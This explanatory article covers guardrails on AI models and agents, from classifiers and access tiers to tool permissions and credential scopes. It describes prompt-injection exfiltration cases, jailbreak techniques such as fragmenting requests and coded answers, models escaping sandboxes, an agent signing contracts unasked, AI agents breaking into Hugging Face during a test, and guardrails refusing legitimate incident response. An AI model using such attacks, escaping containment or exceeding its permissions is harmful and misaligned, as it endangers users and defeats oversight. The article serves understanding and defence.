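# Guardrails on AI models: limits on information, permissions for tools, and what happens to risk when they are loosened

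## What a guardrail is and where it acts

A guardrail on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a control that limits what the system tells people or does for them. Some guardrails are behaviour that the developer trained into the AI model. Others are ordinary software and network controls around the model, such as a filter that reads each question, a rule that blocks deletions, or a block on internet access. Developers sometimes loosen guardrails for customers with a legitimate need or for tests that measure everything a model can do, and in 2026 some of those tests reached real people and systems. How much risk loosening a guardrail adds depends on what the guardrail was doing and what other protections were in place.

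### From a model to an agent

The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. On its own, it can explain how to delete a folder but cannot delete one. To act, it needs a second piece of software, the harness, which gives the model its instructions and connects it to tools such as an email account, a calendar or a file store. To use a tool, the model produces a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format that names the tool and gives details such as the file or recipient. The harness passes the request on, the tool runs, and the harness returns the result to the model as text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the harness in similar terms. Others, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call such software a scaffold.

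An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes it from a chatbot by its loop, in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. An agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's expense policy, even though nobody scripted that step.

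Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, which is where the agent runs and what it can reach. The same model can reach different data on a company laptop than on a private phone. An attacker can also exploit a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool, so checking the model alone is not enough to judge whether an agent is safe.

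What an agent writes can also differ from what has happened. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but, as Anthropic points out, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Some guardrails check the agent's text and others check the effects of its actions, so they can give different results for the same task.

### What counts as a guardrail

People use "guardrail" in both a narrow and a broad sense. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) sorts the software that companies put around agents into groups, and it uses "guardrail" only for tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It puts monitoring, access control and gateways (checkpoints between the harness and its tools) in other groups. The broad sense, which covers any control inside or outside the model, is more useful for thinking about risk, because a file permission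 may still block a request that gets past a text filter, and anyone who counts only the filter will misjudge the danger.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three sources of risk. The user may ask for something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may do something that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models leave a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to finish a task. An outsider may also attack the system through the material it handles.

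The best-known attack from outside is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox where one email contains an instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C dates the term to 2022 and traces the weakness to how applications use models. A developer combines trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treats the answer as though the model had kept the two apart, but current language models don't enforce that separation.

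David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection in his title with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent the older attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model's prompt has no equally dependable separation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his warning that the weakness may never go away entirely. He advises reducing the harm that a successful injection can do.

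### Policy, mechanism and evidence

People who say that a system "has a guardrail" may mean a policy, a mechanism, or evidence that the mechanism works. The policy states what the system may and may not do. The mechanism applies the policy, and could be, for example, a classifier (a separate model that labels text or actions as allowed or not) or a setting on a file server.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, advice to AI developers from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides the work into five steps. The developer first turns a usage rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must meet, preferably specifying which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards and gathers evidence that they meet the requirement, for instance by having people try to break them. It also plans regular reassessment, because new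 attacks appear, and decides whether the whole case for the safeguards is good enough.

One of Anthropic's own failures shows why it matters to separate a guardrail's mechanism from its policy. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, could contact only internet addresses on an approved list, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The mechanism worked as designed, since it checked the destination and found it on the list. The policy was at fault because it approved the whole address when the company needed to approve only one customer's use of it. Anthropic now describes each entry on such a list as granting everything the address makes possible.

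Even when a guardrail's policy and mechanism are sound, evidence of how it acted can be missing. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes asking whether an outsider could later establish which policy was triggered, whether the guardrail ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision. Many records would fail this test. Microsoft warns, in guidance on agents' identities and permissions, that a log of only the model's answers, without the tool calls and authorisations behind them, looks like an audit trail but is useless for an investigation.

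Some policies also cannot be enforced perfectly by any mechanism, for mathematical reasons. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. The algorithm is necessary because a guard that never erred would itself be one. A guard can therefore perfectly enforce a ban on one exact phrase, but not a ban on any program that would delete a file when run, because no algorithm can decide whether every possible program would do so.

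The theorem rules out a general guarantee but gives no error rate, so an imperfect guard may still stop nearly everything that matters. The same work includes another point that seems at least as important in practice. A policy can be wrong even if a guard enforces it perfectly, and a guard that withholds permissible information may keep people from learning about a danger or how to remedy it.

### Telling, reading and acting

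"Access to information" can mean what a model may tell a user, such as whether it will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. It can also mean what data an agent may read, such as whether it can open the payroll folder. Permission to act is separate from both. For example, an agent may be allowed to read every message in an inbox but not to send one.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between content safety, which prevents harmful text, and execution safety, which prevents unauthorised tool calls. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, covers content safety and does not check whether a tool call is authorised. Good results on one kind of safety are also weak evidence of the other. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* cites research in which a model's refusals in text poorly predicted whether its tool calls were safe.

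A credential, the digital key that opens an account or a database, usually controls what an agent can read, but it often opens more than the task requires. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe an agent that has to summarise the issues from one engineering project with a credential that opens many. The database would accept a request to read a different project, even though the task doesn't call for it. A person with the same credential would normally open only the few records the work required, whereas an agent can read all of them.

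Even the right record may contain a password or an injected instruction, so Millstone and colleagues separate the decision to authorise a call from the decision about how much of the result the agent should see. They add a decision about whether the timing and circumstances are right for the call. For example, a software release may be within the agent's role and reveal nothing secret, but still need someone's approval after hours.

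Permissions to read and to act are more dangerous in combination. An agent that handles private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out has everything needed for a leak, even if each permission looked reasonable when granted. Microsoft makes the same point about an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, where each connection may look low-risk on its own.

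### The layers a request meets

Nine kinds of guardrail can act on a request to a commercial AI product, roughly in the order below. Few products use all nine, and the method for deciding what to allow differs for each kind.

| Layer | What it does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Settles who may use the system, or a particular version of it | Fixed rule once someone has set the criteria |
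| Input classifier | Labels the incoming request as allowed or not | Probability |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions from the company that deploys it | Probability: the model usually follows them, but nothing compels it |
| Trained refusal | Leads the model itself to decline a request | Probability |
| Output classifier | Labels the model's answer as allowed or not | Probability |
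| Tool permission | Sets which action may run, on which object, under which conditions | Fixed rule |
| Approval | Pauses an action until a person or a reviewing model agrees | Fixed pause, fallible judgement |
| Sandbox and network limits | Confine what running software can touch and which addresses it can contact | Fixed rule |
| Monitoring | Watches the running system and raises an alarm | Mostly probability |

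Whether guardrails work by probability or by fixed rules matters more than their exact order. Prompts, classifiers and training shape what a model tends to do, as Anthropic puts it, but they do not limit what it could do. The tendency can be strong, as in a public test of prompt injection where single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to each failure, the figure was 5 to 6 per cent.

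Some attacks also contain nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a prepared prompt that buried a request for secret credentials among routine steps. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general. But the reason for the failure applies to other attacks too, because those defences take the user's wishes as their reference point and the instruction came from the user.

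A fixed rule does not depend on recognising the attack. If a password never enters the sandbox, neither a confused model nor a clever outsider can extract it from there. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, therefore favours fixed rules wherever code can check the requirement, such as the format of a message or the route it may take. Code can't check many other requirements. For example, deciding whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a poisoner takes judgement, which can be wrong.

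Fixed rules can also miss some actions, because a control can check only what passes through it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including some that never cross the checkpoint between harness and tools. By their analysis, five of the 15 escape every design they considered except one that works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Their trial workload used only four of the paths, so much of that finding rests on reasoning about the designs rather than testing them.

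An approval requirement can reliably pause an agent, but its value depends on the judgment of the person who answers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted roughly 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention as the prompts piled up. The company has since handed many of these decisions to a classifier, which stops about 83 per cent of the actions in which the agent oversteps.

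The layers also affect one another, since a judgement about a user can change how the model behaves. OpenAI can make its GPT-6 Astra model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company also monitors all of the model's tool-using work for customers. In a related account of its new monitoring, OpenAI describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An alert on that timescale can shorten a long intrusion but comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

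### An office assistant clears out a project

Suppose an employee tells an AI office assistant to clear out an old project. The assistant is an agent that can read and send the employee's email and can read, change and delete files on the company's shared drive. The request is ordinary but vague. "Clear out" might mean archive or delete, and the folder may hold contracts that another department still needs.

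The access layer lets the request in because the employee has signed in to a product the company pays for. The input classifier finds nothing dangerous in a sentence about tidying up. The system prompt may contain an instruction to ask before deleting anything, which the model will probably follow. The request doesn't trigger trained refusal, although training may lead the model to ask which files the employee means. The output classifier passes a harmless-looking plan. Five layers have now let the request through without any obvious mistake, and no files have been deleted. When the model produces a call to delete the folder, tool permission determines whether that call may run on that folder. If the rule requires approval, the employee sees the proposed deletion and accepts or declines it, perhaps without reading the list of files. The sandbox keeps the command away from any folder the company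 did not connect. Monitoring may detect the burst of deletions, but by then the files have to be restored from a backup, if there is one.

An agent repeats parts of this sequence as it works, because every email and file it opens comes back to the model as new input. The people who wrote those emails and files never passed the access check. If an old project email contains a hidden instruction to send the folder's contents to an outside address, a classifier that reads only what the employee types will miss it. Anthropic routes tool calls in two of its products through software that can inspect returned material before the model reads it, but acknowledges that this scanning adds delay and is not a perfect defence. If the scan misses the instruction and the model follows it, only a permission, an approval step or a network limit can stop the assistant from sending the files out of the company.

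## Limits on the information a model gives out

The request to clear out a project passed the model's trained refusal and both classifiers because it asked for nothing dangerous. Developers built those layers mainly to stop people from learning things like how to make a nerve agent or break into a company's network. A developer can also reserve some answers for customers whose identity and work it has checked.

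### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, which does little to make it refuse requests. Refusals come from later training. The developer may collect sample requests with good replies, including refusals of the harmful ones, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it tends to reply in the same way. Raters may also compare two replies to the same request, and further training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If raters favour a refusal when someone asks for a poison recipe and an answer when someone asks which cleaning products not to mix, the model learns to respond differently to the two requests. The result is a learned tendency rather than a rule someone wrote, and it extends imperfectly to requests unlike the training examples.

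A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get round this tendency. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested refusal training against a sample of jailbreak prompts from attackers in a bounty programme. A "helpful-only" version of the model, with no training to avoid harm, gave a substantially harmful answer to about 16 per cent of the prompts. The version with refusal training did so for about 14 per cent. The helpful-only figure is probably so low because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to disguise them.

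Undisguised requests give nearly the opposite result. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5 per cent of them with all the usual safeguards on and 2.0 per cent with the outer filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from the same model and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. The model's own refusals therefore did nearly all the blocking on these requests. OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with the most sensitive requests, so it can't show how much the outer filters get in the way of everyday defensive work. But together, the results for disguised and undisguised requests suggest that refusal training works against people who ask plainly, and that developers need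 something else for people who word their requests carefully.

### Building a classifier from a written policy

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, while the permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. They found the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals, presumably because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would tend to flag all chemistry.

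A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, along with answers to them, and a second model removes any accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. A third model invents new attacks, and the team adds harmless material from contractors. The team then trains a language model on these labelled examples to predict whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. When the policy changes, the team can edit the list and generate new examples without collecting real conversations about weapons.

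The 2025 design uses two such classifiers, one on the input and one on the output. After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. In training, every partial answer carries the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict from the partial text whether the whole will be harmful. Later in training, its score depends increasingly on its highest estimate so far, because in use a single high estimate ends the answer.

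Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for flagging inputs and outputs by trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful flags. For everyday conversations of several turns, the system's rate of wrongful flags could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than an unguarded system's. The limit was 5 per cent for single questions and 5 percentage points for a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

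### What the classifiers stopped and what they cost

To test a first prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated that 183 people took an active part and spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests, which would make it useless as a product.

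An improved version used smaller classifiers and a policy limited to chemical weapons. It blocked over 95 per cent of a set of attacks that its training had not covered, compared with 14 per cent for the model's own refusals. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. These are good results, but software generated the attacks. People spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic, and the abstract can easily be misread as saying that one system achieved both results. The improved method wrongly refused more traffic, about 1.74 per cent, when the team applied it to all four kinds of weapon.

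An attacker once appeared to have a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that later attackers found two weaknesses in the design itself. Some attackers split a forbidden request into fragments and scattered them through harmless material to get it past the input classifier. Others got the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. These attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. This variation worried the researchers, because a future attack might get past the classifiers and do less damage to the answers.

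Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It took 50 per cent more computing power to run, so they added a smaller classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces internally while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing power and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. For those exchanges, the final score combines the probe, with a weight of 0.55, and the exchange classifier, with a weight of 0.45, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of screening in stages to work on object detection in 2001.

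| Design | Computing cost (2025-style design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute, since the final version uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, but when they reran the older design, its rate was only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The improvement in resistance to jailbreaks is also less certain. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in the final version after an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, so a second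 would have doubled the rate and put it slightly above those of the two intermediate designs. Nobody in that exercise found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-classifier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, most refusals may be of harmless requests, because harmful requests may be far rarer than that. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct.

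In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harm is this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on *f* than on *c*. Halving the wrongful flags would nearly double that share, while raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 per cent would hardly change it.

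Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of about 10 million | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, so it flags more | 99 | 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
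| As in the example | 95 | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Higher, so it flags less | 80 | 1,000 | about 1 in 14 |

Lowering the threshold here catches four more harmful requests but wrongly flags 90,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad the four would be and what happens to flagged requests. Giving slightly weaker answers to 90,000 harmless requests is much easier to tolerate than refusing them all or having staff read them.

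Screening in stages makes the second stage's flags more likely to be correct. If the first stage sends 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second, including nearly all the harmful requests, those requests are about 18 times as common there as in traffic overall.

The missed requests are harder to interpret, because someone trying to build a weapon needs many answers. If each request had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who needed ten particular answers would almost never get them all on the first try. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, since a method that works on one question will probably work on the other nine. Anthropic therefore paid its attackers to look for a universal jailbreak.

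### One model at several levels of access

A classifier receives the text of a request but usually little information about the person who sent it. With access tiers, a developer can apply a strict threshold to the public and a looser one to customers it has vetted.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the product told the user. The same happened with suspected distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they would catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards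 in Mythos and released it to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

A company that hosts its model can also withdraw it or change its safeguards after release. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. They returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

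Anthropic has since made Fable's safeguards less intrusive, partly by improving its classifiers and partly by loosening its policy. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, programmers could expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than before. Part of the drop came from allowing Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which its predecessor's safeguards had blocked. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocks isn't enough to verify this, because it falls both when a classifier makes fewer mistakes and when the developer permits more.

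Because the two products share a model, the difference between their test scores gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. On a test of scientific work, the 5.2 versions scored 74.6 and 75.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even with the classifiers lifted, the model itself still refuses some requests. Mythos 5.1 declined malicious programming and computer-use requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models.

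Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, loosens trained refusals as well as outer filters. Its Blue tier, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters. The Red tier provides models that OpenAI has retrained for security work, and this retraining accounts for the jump from 2.0 to 95.0 per cent in OpenAI's test.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received tighter limits. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could use it for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits. Fortune had earlier reported that the full abilities went to a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US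 government. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version for security research, initially for selected Red customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes how even these customers face limits on requests that could severely harm essential services.

### What the companies check

OpenAI lists several safeguards for Daybreak, namely identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions to approved uses, and legal attestations, in which customers formally vouch for what they declare. Since September 2026, individual account holders have also had to use a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. For GPT-6 Cyber, automated requests must by default come from an approved network, and IBTimes Australia reports a further check that the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised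 to do.

Anthropic takes applications through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. On its product page for Mythos 5.2, it describes the customers as vetted organisations but does not give the criteria. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to admit more, including some abroad.

Most of the checks Anthropic makes before giving access concern the customer. An identity check can establish that an account belongs to a real security firm, and an attestation gives Anthropic grounds to act if the firm lied. Neither shows whether a particular request concerns a system the firm is authorized to attack. Anthropic relies on monitoring for that, and by default it keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days to make the monitoring possible. It is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs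 on data in the customer's own storage.

### Requests that help attackers and defenders alike

Vetting the customer matters most for dual-use requests, where the same answer could help someone protect a system or attack it. If the two requests are worded identically, a classifier can't distinguish them by their wording. A programmer, for example, often needs to know how an attacker would exploit a flaw in order to fix it. In biology, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the model outperformed specialised ones. The same skill could help someone develop treatments or design a dangerous virus.

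A developer can still allow some cybersecurity requests and restrict others, as Anthropic has done with Fable. Since version 5.1, Fable may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it or search compiled programs for flaws go to an Opus model. Anthropic presumably made this distinction because defenders usually have the source code, while outsiders often have only the compiled program. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyber tasks, accepting that some benign requests would still be blocked.

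In July 2026, guardrails hindered a security investigation at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents had broken into its systems, and its staff wanted to use AI to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

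The disclosure names no provider, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models that blocked the requests as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face gives no figure for the time it lost and explicitly declines to treat the episode as an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Many other defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

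Access tiers are meant to solve this, and OpenAI lists incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue. But a company can't wait for approval in the middle of a break-in. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves.

### Models that anyone can modify

Hugging Face could do this because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Most of the controls described above don't come with the weights. Input and output classifiers, account checks and monitoring all run on the developer's servers, so people who download a model can run it without them. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others may add its own filters, but a determined attacker doesn't have to use that company.

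Trained refusals come with the weights, so an ordinary user may still encounter them. But they are only a tendency produced by training, and further training can remove it. OpenAI's move from 2.0 to 95.0 per cent shows how far retraining can shift a model's willingness to answer. OpenAI did this with its own model and considerable resources, so the figures don't show what resources an outsider would need to do the same to someone else's model. But unlike the owner of a hosted model, the publisher of an open-weight model can't stop outsiders from trying.

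A developer cannot take back a model it has published. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for every customer and return it with another classifier. If someone finds a jailbreak for a published model, its developer can release a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. Distillation can also transfer abilities from a hosted model to an open one, which is part of why Anthropic tries to block it.

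Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how close the best open-weight models come to the restricted ones. The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence for it. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whether the intruders were running a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and OpenAI later established that the intruders were its own models, in the middle of a test.

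## Permissions for what an agent may read, send, change or delete

People who download an open-weight model can run it without its developer's filters, but the model can't open a company's mailbox or empty its shared drive until someone connects it to them. The owner of the mailbox or drive sets permissions for what a connected agent may do there, and the same permissions can apply whichever model the agent uses. They matter most when a model has misunderstood its user or is following a hidden instruction, because its own judgement has already failed.

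### The parts of a permission

"The assistant may use email" leaves too much open to be a useful permission. A complete one settles:

- whose authority the agent uses
- which tool it may call
- which arguments it may supply (the details of the call, such as a recipient or a date)
- which object it may act on
- what must be true at the time
- whether a call that meets these conditions goes ahead, waits for approval or fails.

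For example, an office assistant acting for an employee may use its "move" tool to put a file in the archive only if the file is in the old project's folder and nobody has it open. A call that meets both conditions needs no approval.

An agent may act under its own identity, use its user's authority or mix the two. Microsoft finds that teams often fail to decide which, so after an incident they may be unable to tell who authorised the action. The choice also affects what the agent can reach. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security non-profit, describes a tool that should read only the current user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. An employee using such a tool might see a colleague's salary letter by asking the assistant for it.

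An action can also satisfy every limit on the tool and still fall outside the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription to continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI would let routine invoices through and require separate approval for any new commitment. Code could enforce this by requiring every payment to include the number of an invoice that someone has already approved.

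### Allow, ask or deny

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that takes these decisions out of the model's hands. The model proposes a tool call, and a function *D* maps the proposal to one of three outcomes:

*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The state is the current condition of the system, including whether the agent is in read-only mode. The policy is a set of rules, each with an outcome that applies only when a call passes three tests, one each for the tool's name, the arguments and the state. The object of the action, such as a file's location, is usually one of the arguments. The rules have no separate field for authority, so a developer has to represent it in the state or rely on the credential behind the tool.

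Several rules may match the same call, so Agentao checks them in a fixed order:

1. If the action is one that the system treats as never safe, deny it.
2. If the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something, deny the call.
3. If a ban set for this particular run matches, deny the call.
4. Go through the rules set by the user or by the host (the application that runs the agent), and apply the first that matches.
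5. If none matches, do the same with the rules for the agent's current mode.
6. If there is still no match, ask if the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

The first three steps can only deny, so a permissive rule further down can't override them. In step 4, the order of the rules decides the result. Suppose one rule allows the assistant to move any file in the project folder and another makes it ask before moving a contract. If the general rule comes first, the assistant will move contracts without asking. Some other permission systems apply the strictest rule that matches, so order doesn't matter, but exceptions are harder to write.

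Two details of the procedure look risky. Agentao's "plan" mode lets the agent inspect things but not change files. Only read-only mode has its own check in step 2, so if the restrictions of plan mode are among the rules in step 5, a broad "allow" in step 4 would override them. Step 6 also lets a tool run unquestioned if nobody remembered to require confirmation. Agentao rejects tools it doesn't recognise, but this doesn't help when a familiar tool is described wrongly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on accurate descriptions of tools, and they did not measure how often it reaches the right decision. For an agent with access to email, ending in "deny" would be a safer default, though it would block more work.

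A rule is also only as reliable as the facts it tests. In one of their examples, a customer service agent may look up a customer, search help articles and draft a reply. It may send the reply only if the call includes a confidence score of at least 0.9. The model supplies that score, so a model that is confused or following a hidden instruction can supply a high one. The model also supplies the recipient's address, but a rule about recipients checks the address the message will actually go to, so giving a false address would not get around the rule.

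An "ask" permission works only if someone is there to answer. For an agent that runs overnight, Jin and colleagues have the host choose the available tools in advance. If the agent tries a denied action, the run fails visibly so an operator can investigate.

### Credentials and their scopes

Even if the harness wrongly allows a call, the mail service may still refuse it. The service looks at the credential that comes with the call, and each credential has one or more scopes, which define what its holder can do. Google offers several for Gmail, including these:

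| Gmail scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Read-only | View messages and settings |
| Send | Send email |
| Compose | Manage drafts and send email |
| Modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently without going through the bin |
| Full | Read, compose, send and permanently delete email |

Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. This applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its current task needs. An assistant that summarises email needs only to read it. OWASP gives the example of such an assistant with a ready-made tool that can also send messages. An attacker could then use a prompt injection in an incoming email to make the assistant send out sensitive information.

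OWASP suggests that the developer could prevent this with a tool that can only read, a credential with a read-only scope, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every message. For a summarising assistant, the read-only scope is probably the most dependable, because Gmail will still block outgoing messages if the tool has an unexpected feature or the harness has a bug. An assistant that has to send replies would need a different protection.

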